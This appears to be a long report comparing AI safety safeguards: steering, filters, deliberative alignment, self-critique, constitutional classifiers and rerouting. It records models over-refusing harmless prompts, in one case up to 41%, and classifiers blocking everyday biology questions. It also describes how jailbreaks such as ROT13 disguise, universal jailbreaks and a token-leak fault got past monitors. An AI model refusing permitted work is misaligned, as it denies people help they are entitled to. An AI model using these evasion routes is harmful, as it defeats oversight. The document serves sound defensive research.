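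*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models still underuse the dialect's grammatical features. It doesn't attribute the underuse to detoxification, and a shortage of training text in the dialect could explain it just as well.

### Quotation, reclaimed slurs and dialect

Toxicity is the most visible of the five harms, but even a slur can be harmless in context. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise a harassment complaint and include an employee's exact words. Steering would tend to soften the quotation, which would falsify the evidence, and a filter that reads only the answer might block it. An exchange check, which also reads the request, can identify the words as a quotation from the complaint that the manager needs.

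Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) shows that classifiers that miss this distinction also suppress posts by people who quote hate speech to oppose it. Prompt checks carry the same risk. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models asked to rewrite hate speech without the hate tended to refuse the more toxic inputs, which need rewriting most.

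Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the people they target disagree about them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the relevant communities about 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Agreement within each group ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A follow-up audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), compared eight language models and moderation systems with these judgements and found that none agreed with them reliably. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Because community members agree so little, part of this failure comes from the task rather than the systems. But some errors are clear, such as toxicity classifiers also flagging queer slang terms that aren't reclaimed slurs (*SLAyiNG*, 2025).

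This problem affects some checks more than others, because people write in dialect and use reclaimed slurs, while a chatbot rarely needs to. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model generally shouldn't use reclaimed terms because it has no identity of its own, though they accept exceptions. Dialogue in a novel seems to be one. If they are right, bias against minority language does the most damage in a prompt check, because that check judges the user's own words, while an answer check mostly judges the model's standard English. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of image generators, is consistent with this. It traces the penalty for dialect to the guardrails that process text and finds the image model itself largely unbiased.

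Welbl and colleagues noticed that cutting text off after a fixed number of tokens can leave a fragment such as "ass", which sets off classifiers even if the full word was "assistant". This problem arises constantly when a steering method or monitor acts on every token, and checking at the end of a sentence avoids it.

### Choosing between steering and filtering

Filtering takes less computation than steering when toxic drafts are rare, because steering adds computation to every answer, while resampling adds it only when a draft fails. If a share p of drafts fail and the failures are independent, resampling adds p/(1 − p) drafts per answer on average. SASA added about 7% to the running time on Llama-2-7B, so resampling is faster as long as fewer than about 6% of drafts fail (ignoring the small amount of time the filter takes). For RAD, which added 93%, the break-even point is 48%. In the production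 traffic that Hu and colleagues replayed, the answer filter blocked about 0.1% of requests, so redrafting would add almost no computation.

Filtering also leaves accepted answers unchanged and can take the prompt into account. So for a chatbot with reasonable safety training, the best way to handle toxic language is probably to let the model write normally, check each sentence together with the prompt before showing it, and redraft any that fail. This fits the earlier results on hate and violence, where filtering answers preserved far more useful replies than filtering prompts.

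Steering makes more sense than filtering for a raw model that often writes abuse, or for a service that has to show each word immediately and so can't withdraw a bad sentence. Most of the evidence comes from small models that continued a web sentence for 20 or 25 tokens, so the better choice could be different in long conversations with current models. An operator can also combine steering and filtering by steering only the second draft, after the first fails the filter. Ordinary answers then keep their fluency, and steering is used for the difficult prompts, where plain resampling tends to produce more abuse.

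## Should a model reason about harm before answering or criticise its draft afterwards?

The filters described so far are mostly separate programs, but a developer can also have the model itself judge whether an answer would be harmful. The model can reason about the request before it answers, or it can write a draft and then criticise it. Criticism has the advantage that the model can examine the draft as well as the request. But a model that misses a problem while writing may also miss it when rereading.

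### Reasoning from a written policy

Deliberative alignment trains a reasoning model to recall its developer's safety policy and apply it before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the training:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it safety-related prompts together with the relevant policy text, and record its reasoning and answers. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out the poor ones.
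3. Delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the policy from memory.
4. Improve the reasoning with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can read the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take payments for a porn site without the police being able to trace them. The user disguises the request with ROT13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so a word filter on the prompt would find only gibberish. The model decodes the message in its reasoning trace, considers the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

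OpenAI trained o1 this way and reported that it was better than GPT-4o and other leading models at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) while still answering harmless prompts. But o1 was also more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks were designed for models that don't deliberate, so attacks aimed at the reasoning itself might work better.

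OpenAI later changed what its models reason about. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the older training taught models to decide whether to refuse based largely on the user's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely when the question sounded neutral, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

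GPT-5's training rewards the answer instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where each score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on both the prompt and the final answer. Suppose dangerous instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a stock refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. This is an exchange check used during training, although the trained model still has to plan a safe answer before it has a finished draft to examine.

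Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The newer training made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety on clearly malicious prompts about the same. It also raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because a stock refusal gets the lowest score on that scale.

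### How much does the reasoning change?

Reasoning first can help when the model answers only if it can still change the decision to comply or refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that most prompts get the same decision with and without reasoning. It also tested how early the decision forms, by training a linear probe on each model's hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace, before any visible reasoning. Across four models, the probe ranked a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen answer that complied 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only the first word of the trace did little better than guessing.

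They also cut traces off after the first 20% and generated eight final responses from each one. They measured disagreement among the eight as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refused. This is 1 when refusals and compliance are evenly split and 0 when every response agrees. The average was below 0.2 for every model; a trace that led to the same decision 95% of the time would score 0.19. The rest of the trace often looked like deliberation, with sentences alternately favouring refusal and compliance, but about 74% of these reversals occurred when one outcome already had a probability of at least 95%.

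Training on policy-based reasoning may improve the model's initial decision, even if the reasoning trace adds little afterwards. If so, deliberative alignment would help mainly through training, and operators could shorten the reasoning without losing much safety.

The training also doesn't remove all unsafe behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had stronger reasoning models write policy-based reasoning and trained six smaller models on it. The smaller models still gave some unsafe answers, but in many of those cases, most of eight new attempts at the same prompt were safe. When a trained model answered unsafely, its hidden states were also closer to those of the model before training, which suggests that the old behaviour had survived.

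Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose among eight finished answers, picking the one whose hidden state was least like the original model's. Successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. Scores on two tests of general ability also fell, by about 8% and 11%, though Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of ability as minimal. Writing eight answers also takes much more computing than writing one. Even so, the result shows that choosing among finished answers can catch harm that reasoning beforehand missed.

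Reasoning first can also make a model refuse too much. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two kinds of safety training on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and to 36.4% with the other. Both trained versions refused every harmful request stated directly in the text, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the harmful aim together from fragments.

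### Writing, criticising and revising

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, a helpful model first drafts an answer to a harmful request. The developers then ask it to critique the draft using a written principle, such as an instruction to identify anything dangerous or unethical. The model rewrites the draft to fix the faults it listed, and can repeat the process with another principle.

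The developers fine-tune the model on the revised answers. In a second phase, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI therefore uses criticism of drafts to create training data, and the finished model answers users without the delay of running the loop. OpenAI argues that this method loses information, because the model trains on the results of applying the principles but not on the principles themselves.

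Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs a similar loop while the user waits. Without extra training, one model writes an answer, gives itself feedback and revises, repeating until it finds nothing more to fix or reaches a limit. The method improved results on tasks such as writing dialogue and making code easier to read, but hardly helped with mathematics.

### When should criticism help?

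Criticism should help when recognising a fault is easier than avoiding it. For example, it is easier to notice that a finished poem is missing a required word than to plan every line around that word. Criticism should also help when the critic has information that the writer lacked, such as a policy, a customer's record or the result of running code. Without either advantage, the critic is likely to miss the same faults as the writer.

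Criticising a draft can also make it worse. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 mathematics problems wrong. On review, it corrects 30 of the wrong answers but changes 45 of the right ones to wrong ones, leaving 115 errors.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that when models reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback, their accuracy usually stayed the same or fell. Some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which isn't possible in ordinary use. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found little good evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself works, except in tasks that suit the method unusually well. Correction worked better with reliable outside feedback or extensive training.

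Criticism can probably reduce toxic language more than these findings suggest. If the 1,000 answers were chat replies and 100 contained insults, the same review would remove 30 insults. The 45 needless revisions might make some replies duller, but they would rarely add an insult.

A model's confidence is a poor substitute for criticism, though. When Pathmanathan and Huang picked the answer the model was most confident in, attacks succeeded 46% to 87% more often than when the model gave only one answer.

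### The dispute over moral self-correction

Researchers use the term moral self-correction for a simple version of this loop, in which they tell a model to make its previous answer less toxic or biased but don't say what is wrong with it. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on six models. For 500 toxic sentence openings, each model wrote a completion and then revised it four times. They also ran the experiment in reverse, asking models to make completions of 500 harmless openings more offensive. The table shows average toxicity scores from two classifiers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

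| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 revisions | Reverse test, first draft | Reverse test, after 1 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.311 | 0.025 | 0.877 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.035 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.017 | 0.778 |
| Zephyr-7B alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.711 |
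| Zephyr-7B beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.601 |

The first revision produced between 83% and 94% of the total improvement, so an operator would gain little from further revisions. The reverse test suggests that the models were following an instruction about style rather than a settled preference for clean text.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that toxicity fell and then settled within about six rounds of self-correction on average. They regard this stability as a strength of the method, but it depends on the instructions. When they inserted an immoral instruction partway through, the model's hidden states immediately shifted towards toxicity, regardless of progress in earlier rounds. Scores can also settle at a bad level, as LFM2's did at 0.311.

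Some of the same researchers were more sceptical in an earlier paper, *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024). They compared Mistral-7B's hidden states with a direction that a toxicity classifier had learned. The text became less toxic over several rounds of self-correction, but the hidden states moved only from about 1.03 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2. They propose that self-correction is superficial, because it makes clean words more likely without removing much of the toxicity represented inside the model.

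A small shift in a model's hidden states can still have a large effect. Lee and colleagues measured how the instruction to revise changed each model's hidden states, then added that change directly, without giving the instruction. At the best settings they tried, this reduced toxicity more than the instruction did in all six models. Self-correction therefore seems to work much like the activation steering described earlier, with the instruction shifting the hidden states.

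Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested whether models can recognise their own toxic text. They picked two answers at random from one series of revisions and asked the model which was less toxic. Its accuracy was lower than the share of cases in which revising had reduced toxicity, so the model often improved its text but couldn't identify the better version.

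The test is a little unfair because it uses two random answers from the same series, which may be almost equally toxic, while the success rate compares the first answer with the last. But the study also found that outside feedback works better than unaided revision. With Mistral-7B, the average toxicity score fell from 0.053 to 0.043 when the model revised unaided, and to 0.022 when a stronger model commented on its answers. Outside feedback also did better on all 11 of the study's tests of social bias.

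The two sides mostly agree that self-correction lowers measured toxicity, but disagree about whether the model recognises what it is correcting. Recognition may not matter to an operator who only wants fewer insults, but it matters more for faults that a general instruction to be respectful doesn't cover.

Toxicity scores can also be misleading. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the narrator punches someone with "child-sized temples". The revised version keeps the punch and adds a description of the victim's fear, yet its toxicity score drops from 0.98 to 0.001.

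### Drafting an answer before deciding whether to give it

Answer-then-check training combines both approaches by having the model draft an answer and check it within its reasoning trace. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, start from the idea that a jailbreak can hide the purpose of a request, but an answer that fulfils the request usually reveals it. Their model first summarises its intended answer in one to five sentences, then compares the summary with the safety policy, and then answers or refuses. If the operator hides the trace, users see only this last part, so the draft comes before the commitment point.

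The training data contain about 80,000 examples. Most models refuse to draft harmful answers, so Cao and colleagues used one without safety training to write them. Another model summarised each answer, and a third explained which policy, if any, the answer broke. The examples include harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, to discourage over-refusal.

The table compares defences for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful share, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, is averaged over plain requests and seven kinds of jailbreak. The last column is averaged over three sets of harmless prompts.

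| Defence | Answers judged harmful | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 34.7% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard on the finished answer | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| STAIR, which reasons before answering | 5.4% | 23.0% |
| Answer-then-check, fine-tuning only | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Answer-then-check with reinforcement learning | 0.4% | 3.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse or answer straight from the prompt, so it is the best comparison for the value of drafting. Answer-then-check did better on both measures. Its lead was larger against PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt in response to the model's answers. There, 10% of its answers were harmful, compared with 31% for ordinary fine-tuning. Answer-then-check was also trained on more types of jailbreak, but Cao and colleagues report that it still did better across several attacks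 when they trained it on far fewer examples, all from the same source as those used for ordinary fine-tuning.

Answer-then-check's lead over reasoning first is less certain. Cao and colleagues built their own version of deliberative alignment and tested it on two kinds of jailbreak. Llama Guard classified 90.0% of its responses as safe, compared with 93.3% for answer-then-check without reinforcement learning. The two methods refused almost the same share of harmless prompts. On one set, both refused only 2.8%, so reasoning first doesn't inevitably cause the severe over-refusal found in the long-context study.

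The result for reinforcement learning is impressive, but it may not show the value of checking a draft, because the training also rewards the model for making the hidden summary safe. If the summary no longer contains the harmful answer, the model has less to find when it checks, and it is again deciding mostly from the prompt. Repeating the experiment without rewarding safe summaries would show how much the check contributes.

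Llama Guard did poorly on finished answers, even though they give it more text to judge than a short summary does. When Cao and colleagues used Llama Guard as both filter and grader, it still graded about 22% of the responses as unsafe after filtering. They argue that jailbreak prompts can fool the filter as well as the model. If so, an exchange check should sometimes use a plain restatement of the request alongside the answer, because the original wording may be part of the attack.

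Drafting increased Qwen2.5-7B's running time on a set of mathematics problems by about a third, from 58 to 77 seconds. On harmful prompts, it cut the time from 177 to 46 seconds, because the unprotected model often wrote very long answers after a successful attack. A version that Cao and colleagues trained to skip the check on ordinary questions took 62 seconds on the mathematics problems and resisted attacks about as well. Average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests also fell, by about two points for Llama and two and a half for Qwen.

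A model that checks its own draft can also respond more gently than a filter that only blocks. On 153 prompts about self-harm, most of them disguised, two language models used as judges rated the self-checking model's responses above those from the Llama Guard setup in 70% to 83% of comparisons.

For now, a model can probably best use self-judgement against jailbreaks by drafting privately when a request is unusual or suspicious, and answering ordinary questions directly. Drafting adds little when a request openly states a harmful aim, because ordinary safety training already handles most such requests. Without a jailbreak, even the unprotected Llama model responded safely about 99% of the time.

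### A reviewer with its own instructions

An operator can also have a separate reviewer criticise the draft. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) built one for an exercise-coaching app. Before the app sends a message, the reviewer checks it for five kinds of harm: risk of injury, harmful comments about body image, poor handling of mental health, motivation through guilt, and inaccurate advice. If it finds any, another prompt rewrites the message, using the conversation and the reviewer's reasons. Without this check, the app might encourage a user to keep running despite knee pain, which no general toxicity filter would catch.

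Ten outside researchers wrote 100 test messages, half of them meant to be harmful. The reviewer caught 96% of the harmful ones, and 78% of the messages it flagged were harmful. The developers then decided that seven messages labelled safe were harmful. With those labels corrected, the reviewer caught 97% of the harmful messages, and 90% of the messages it flagged were harmful, which implies that it flagged about 14% of the safe ones. That rate would be high if flagged messages were blocked, but here the user only gets a reworded message.

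The reviewer flagged only about 0.2% of the harmful test messages after rewriting. This figure probably makes the system look safer than it is, because the same classifiers were used to select what to rewrite and to evaluate the result. In the Microsoft test, by contrast, people reviewed the replacements.

Bloom's software runs on GPT-4o, so the reviewer appears to be the same model as the coach with different instructions. Its main advantage is that the developers gave it definitions of harm, written with advice from four experts, and 20 worked examples for each category. The coach might avoid many of the mistakes the reviewer catches if it had those definitions before it started writing. To find out whether the review is worth the wait, the developers could give the coach and the reviewer identical instructions and count how many harmful messages the reviewer still catches.

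## When should hazardous instructions be stopped?

An AI model can't take back a working recipe for a poison once a reader has seen it, because the reader can copy or remember it. An exercise coach that gives bad advice, by contrast, can correct it in the next message. One detailed answer may be enough to carry out a simple crime. Some people who want such answers also hide their purpose, which is rarely a concern with insults.

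These features favour stopping hazardous instructions early, but many of the same questions come from people with good reasons to ask. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. Requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose are called dual-use, and an operator who blocks all of them turns away many doctors and students. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed tests of ways to handle dual-use requests.

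### Anthropic's first system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard models that Anthropic built to protect its language model, Claude, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the prompt. The other monitors the answer as Claude generates it, without access to the prompt, and stops the answer if the estimated risk passes a threshold.

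The name comes from the "constitution" that Anthropic staff wrote to train them, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The developers translated, reworded and disguised these examples to make the guards harder to fool. When a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new training data without first collecting real examples.

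Anthropic tested an early version publicly by inviting 405 people to try to break it, about 183 of whom took an active part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Over more than 3,000 estimated hours, no submitted method got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product.

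Sharma and colleagues then tested the parts separately on a random tenth of the prompts from that programme:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt check | 2% |
| Safety training, prompt check and answer check | 0.5% |

The prompt check stopped most of the attempts, and the answer check stopped three quarters of the rest. This doesn't show that checking prompts works better than checking answers, because the researchers didn't test the answer check alone. The prompt check also came from the version that refused 44% of traffic, and almost any filter looks effective if it can refuse that much. The figure in the first row is low because the testers had often reworded their questions so heavily that even a model without safety training didn't give the dangerous details.

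A later, more practical version used smaller guard models, a longer list of permitted content and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of a varied set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and running the guards increased the computing needed by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

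### When the monitor stops too late

A streaming monitor can detect a harmful answer and still let the reader see too much of it. Sharma and colleagues measured how often this happens using 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. They cut off each answer flagged by the answer check at the point where its score crossed the threshold, then asked a language model whether the text before the cut was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. The system failed to block another 3.3%.

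The public test also uncovered a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the monitor had flagged an answer. One submission had looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that it depended on this fault. The classifier had made the right decision, but the text had passed the commitment point before the decision took effect. For hazardous instructions, developers therefore have to test both the classifier's accuracy and what the whole system displays on the screen.

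### How much does an occasional leak matter?

A single leaked answer is most dangerous when the task is simple. Sharma and colleagues argue that to build a complicated weapon, non-experts would need reliable and detailed answers to most of their questions, because they couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and doesn't try to prevent every leak.

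A simple model in the paper illustrates the point. Suppose a process has N steps, all of which must succeed, and someone with a fully detailed answer completes each step 95% of the time. With half the detail, the rate is 50%. If the guards let through full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step is

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

For one step, the guards therefore cut the chance of success only from 95% to 77%. For ten steps, they cut it from about 60% to 7%. For fifty, the chance falls from about 8% to roughly 2 in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 30,000. (The researchers' own simulation gives a factor of about 100,000.)

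The real factor is probably much smaller. Sharma and colleagues' model, which they present only as an illustration, treats the steps as independent, but people can recover from a mistake by asking follow-up questions, and someone who finds a way past a filter once can often use it again. Still, it seems right that an imperfect filter can offer good protection against a long project but very little against a crime that takes one step.

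### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Anthropic's testers found attacks on the first system that worked because its two guards checked the prompt and the answer separately. In some harmful exchanges the prompt looks innocent, and in some the answer looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two guards with an exchange check. It reads the prompt before the model writes anything, then reads the answer in small batches as the model writes it, checking each batch together with the prompt.

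The classifier trained to judge prompts also worked well on whole exchanges, so this didn't require training a new kind of guard.

To compare the designs, they again paid people to attack them, with eight target questions. They counted a serious failure when one method got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The system with separate checks had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries. The exchange check had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate.

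These counts are too small to establish which system is more robust. If both systems had been equally robust and the failures independent, the exchange check would still have had two or fewer of the fifteen failures about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the result much, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The difference in classifier size is a bigger concern. The exchange check used a larger classifier to read answers than the older system did, and cost 50% more to run, so some of its advantage may come from the larger classifier.

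Other results also support the exchange check, however. Four methods got past the older system on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. Only one method got past the exchange check on all eight, and it took 100 hours. The exchange check also refused less real traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%, so its better record didn't come from blocking more. These results, together with the earlier argument that a checker with more information can do at least as well, make a fairly strong case for exchange checks.

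Attackers who get past the safeguards also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that evaded the older system and measured how accurately Claude Opus 4 answered graduate-level science questions under each. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This is somewhat reassuring, but the gap between the two suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

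### Escalating instead of refusing

Running a large exchange check on every conversation takes a lot of compute, and most conversations don't involve anything dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which determines whether to refuse.

The first classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm there uses only a little extra computing. In the final version, it flagged about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the whole system refused 0.05%. If the first classifier had refused everything it flagged, the system would have refused about 110 times as many requests.

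For the final version, the researchers replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Like most streaming monitors, the probe has to learn from labels for whole exchanges. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph and then diverge, one into a dangerous procedure and the other into safety advice. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% risk throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token t a weight in training of

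wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ), summed over every token s that they score,

where z is the probe's score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores −3 and another 3, the second gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless even when the answer later turns dangerous. The averaging also stops a single odd word from setting off an alarm.

The probe was nearly as robust as a separate classifier that uses several orders of magnitude more compute, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and refuses if the total is too high.

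The table compares the four designs. Computing costs are relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the system with separate checks.

| Design | Cost of the guards | Serious failures | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checks | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange check | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange checks | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
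| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about a fortieth as much computing as the single exchange check. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run a model.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the first system, but that comparison overstates the improvement. The 0.38% baseline comes from a different system with a different constitution, measured on a small sample. Compared with the rebuilt version in the table, the refusal rate fell by about a third, and the two middle designs refused slightly fewer requests than the final one. Some of the refused requests may also have been dangerous.

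No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exists. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half the questions by the time it tested the last two designs.

The cascade changes the trade-off between early and late checks. In the Microsoft comparison, filtering prompts lost many useful answers because every flag led to a block. In the cascade, an early flag leads only to a closer reading, so the operator can look for danger from the first token without refusing many people because of the first check alone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, but its first classifier only determines whether the topic is biology.

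### Training the model to give a safe answer

A general answer to a dual-use question is sometimes better than a refusal. Someone who asks how car thieves operate may want to protect a car, and a general overview would help them without giving a thief much. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards an answer for being both helpful and safe, is meant to produce this kind of response.

Yuan and colleagues taught the model to answer fully when the request is harmless, give only general guidance when details would be risky, or decline with an explanation and some alternatives. Under the new policy behind the training, the response depends on whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, for instance by troubleshooting a procedure. The prompt still matters, because the model should refuse even general information to someone who has announced a plan to hurt people.

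In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison with refusal training, safe completions improved safety most on dual-use requests about illegal activity and on openly malicious requests involving hate. Safety became slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor, since the safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. The decline makes sense because a prompt that states a criminal purpose already contains most of the evidence, and a model that tries to be as helpful as possible has more chances to say too much.

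They also compared two released models: o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the effect of the training.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two controlled models were about equally safe, but the one trained with safe completions was roughly half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. The difference between the released models was larger. GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, and an automatic grader rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

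Reviewers who didn't know which model had written each answer broadly agreed. In the controlled comparison on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the refusing model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusing model more helpful in 30%. The reviewers weren't working from OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a useful independent check, but ordinary readers may not recognise the technical detail that makes an answer dangerous.

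Safe completions and exchange checks work well together. Safe-completion training makes an acceptable first draft more likely, and the exchange check doesn't depend on that training having worked. Neither company has published a test of the combination that measures how much each contributes.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

An operator can also pass a risky request to a less capable model. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered another model of this class too dangerous for general release, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on certain sensitive topics. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless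 requests, but they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Rerouting strengthens the case for an early check because a needless reroute hurts the user less than a needless refusal. In the earlier calculation, a needless refusal was a loss of 1 unit and a harmful answer was a loss of C, so it was best to block when the risk was above 1/(1 + C). If a needless reroute is a loss of only r, and the weaker model's answer is harmless, the threshold becomes r/(r + C). With C = 20 and r = 0.2, the threshold falls from about 5% to about 1%.

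But r isn't small for everyone. At launch, the safeguards rerouted almost all biology queries, including everyday ones, and some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions partway through a task. In August, after rewriting the classifier's constitution, Anthropic cut biology reroutes by about 85%. Constantin reports that questions about symptoms and lab results now get through far more often, while the safeguards still cover areas such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that most of the original reroutes were unnecessary. A check based only on topic is quick and hard to evade, but it can't distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones on the same topic.

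The safeguards also needed repair because they blocked too little. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. The new classifier blocked that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Operators should therefore expect to keep updating these checks, both to stop new jailbreaks and to avoid blocking harmless requests.

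Anthropic offered the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of people who defend computer systems and run infrastructure. This is a sensible way to handle dual-use requests that no filter can resolve. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may ask identical questions and need identical answers, so the evidence to tell them apart has to come from outside the conversation.

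### Harm spread over several conversations

Checking exchanges one at a time works poorly when each is acceptable alone but they are dangerous together. A person could ask for one part of a procedure today and another next week. Neither a prompt check nor an exchange check would cover both requests, so the operator needs to review the account's history.

A user's history can add much more evidence than a single question. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users is planning something dangerous, and a certain kind of borderline question is three times as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. After one such question, the chance that the user is dangerous is still only about 0.03%. After ten, if each counts as independent evidence, the odds have risen by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the chance is about 86%.

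The questions wouldn't be independent in practice. A toxicologist might ask ten borderline questions in a morning, so ten from one account are much weaker evidence than the calculation implies. A reviewer should look for a pattern that fits a harmful project better than a job, and should count a known employer in the user's favour.

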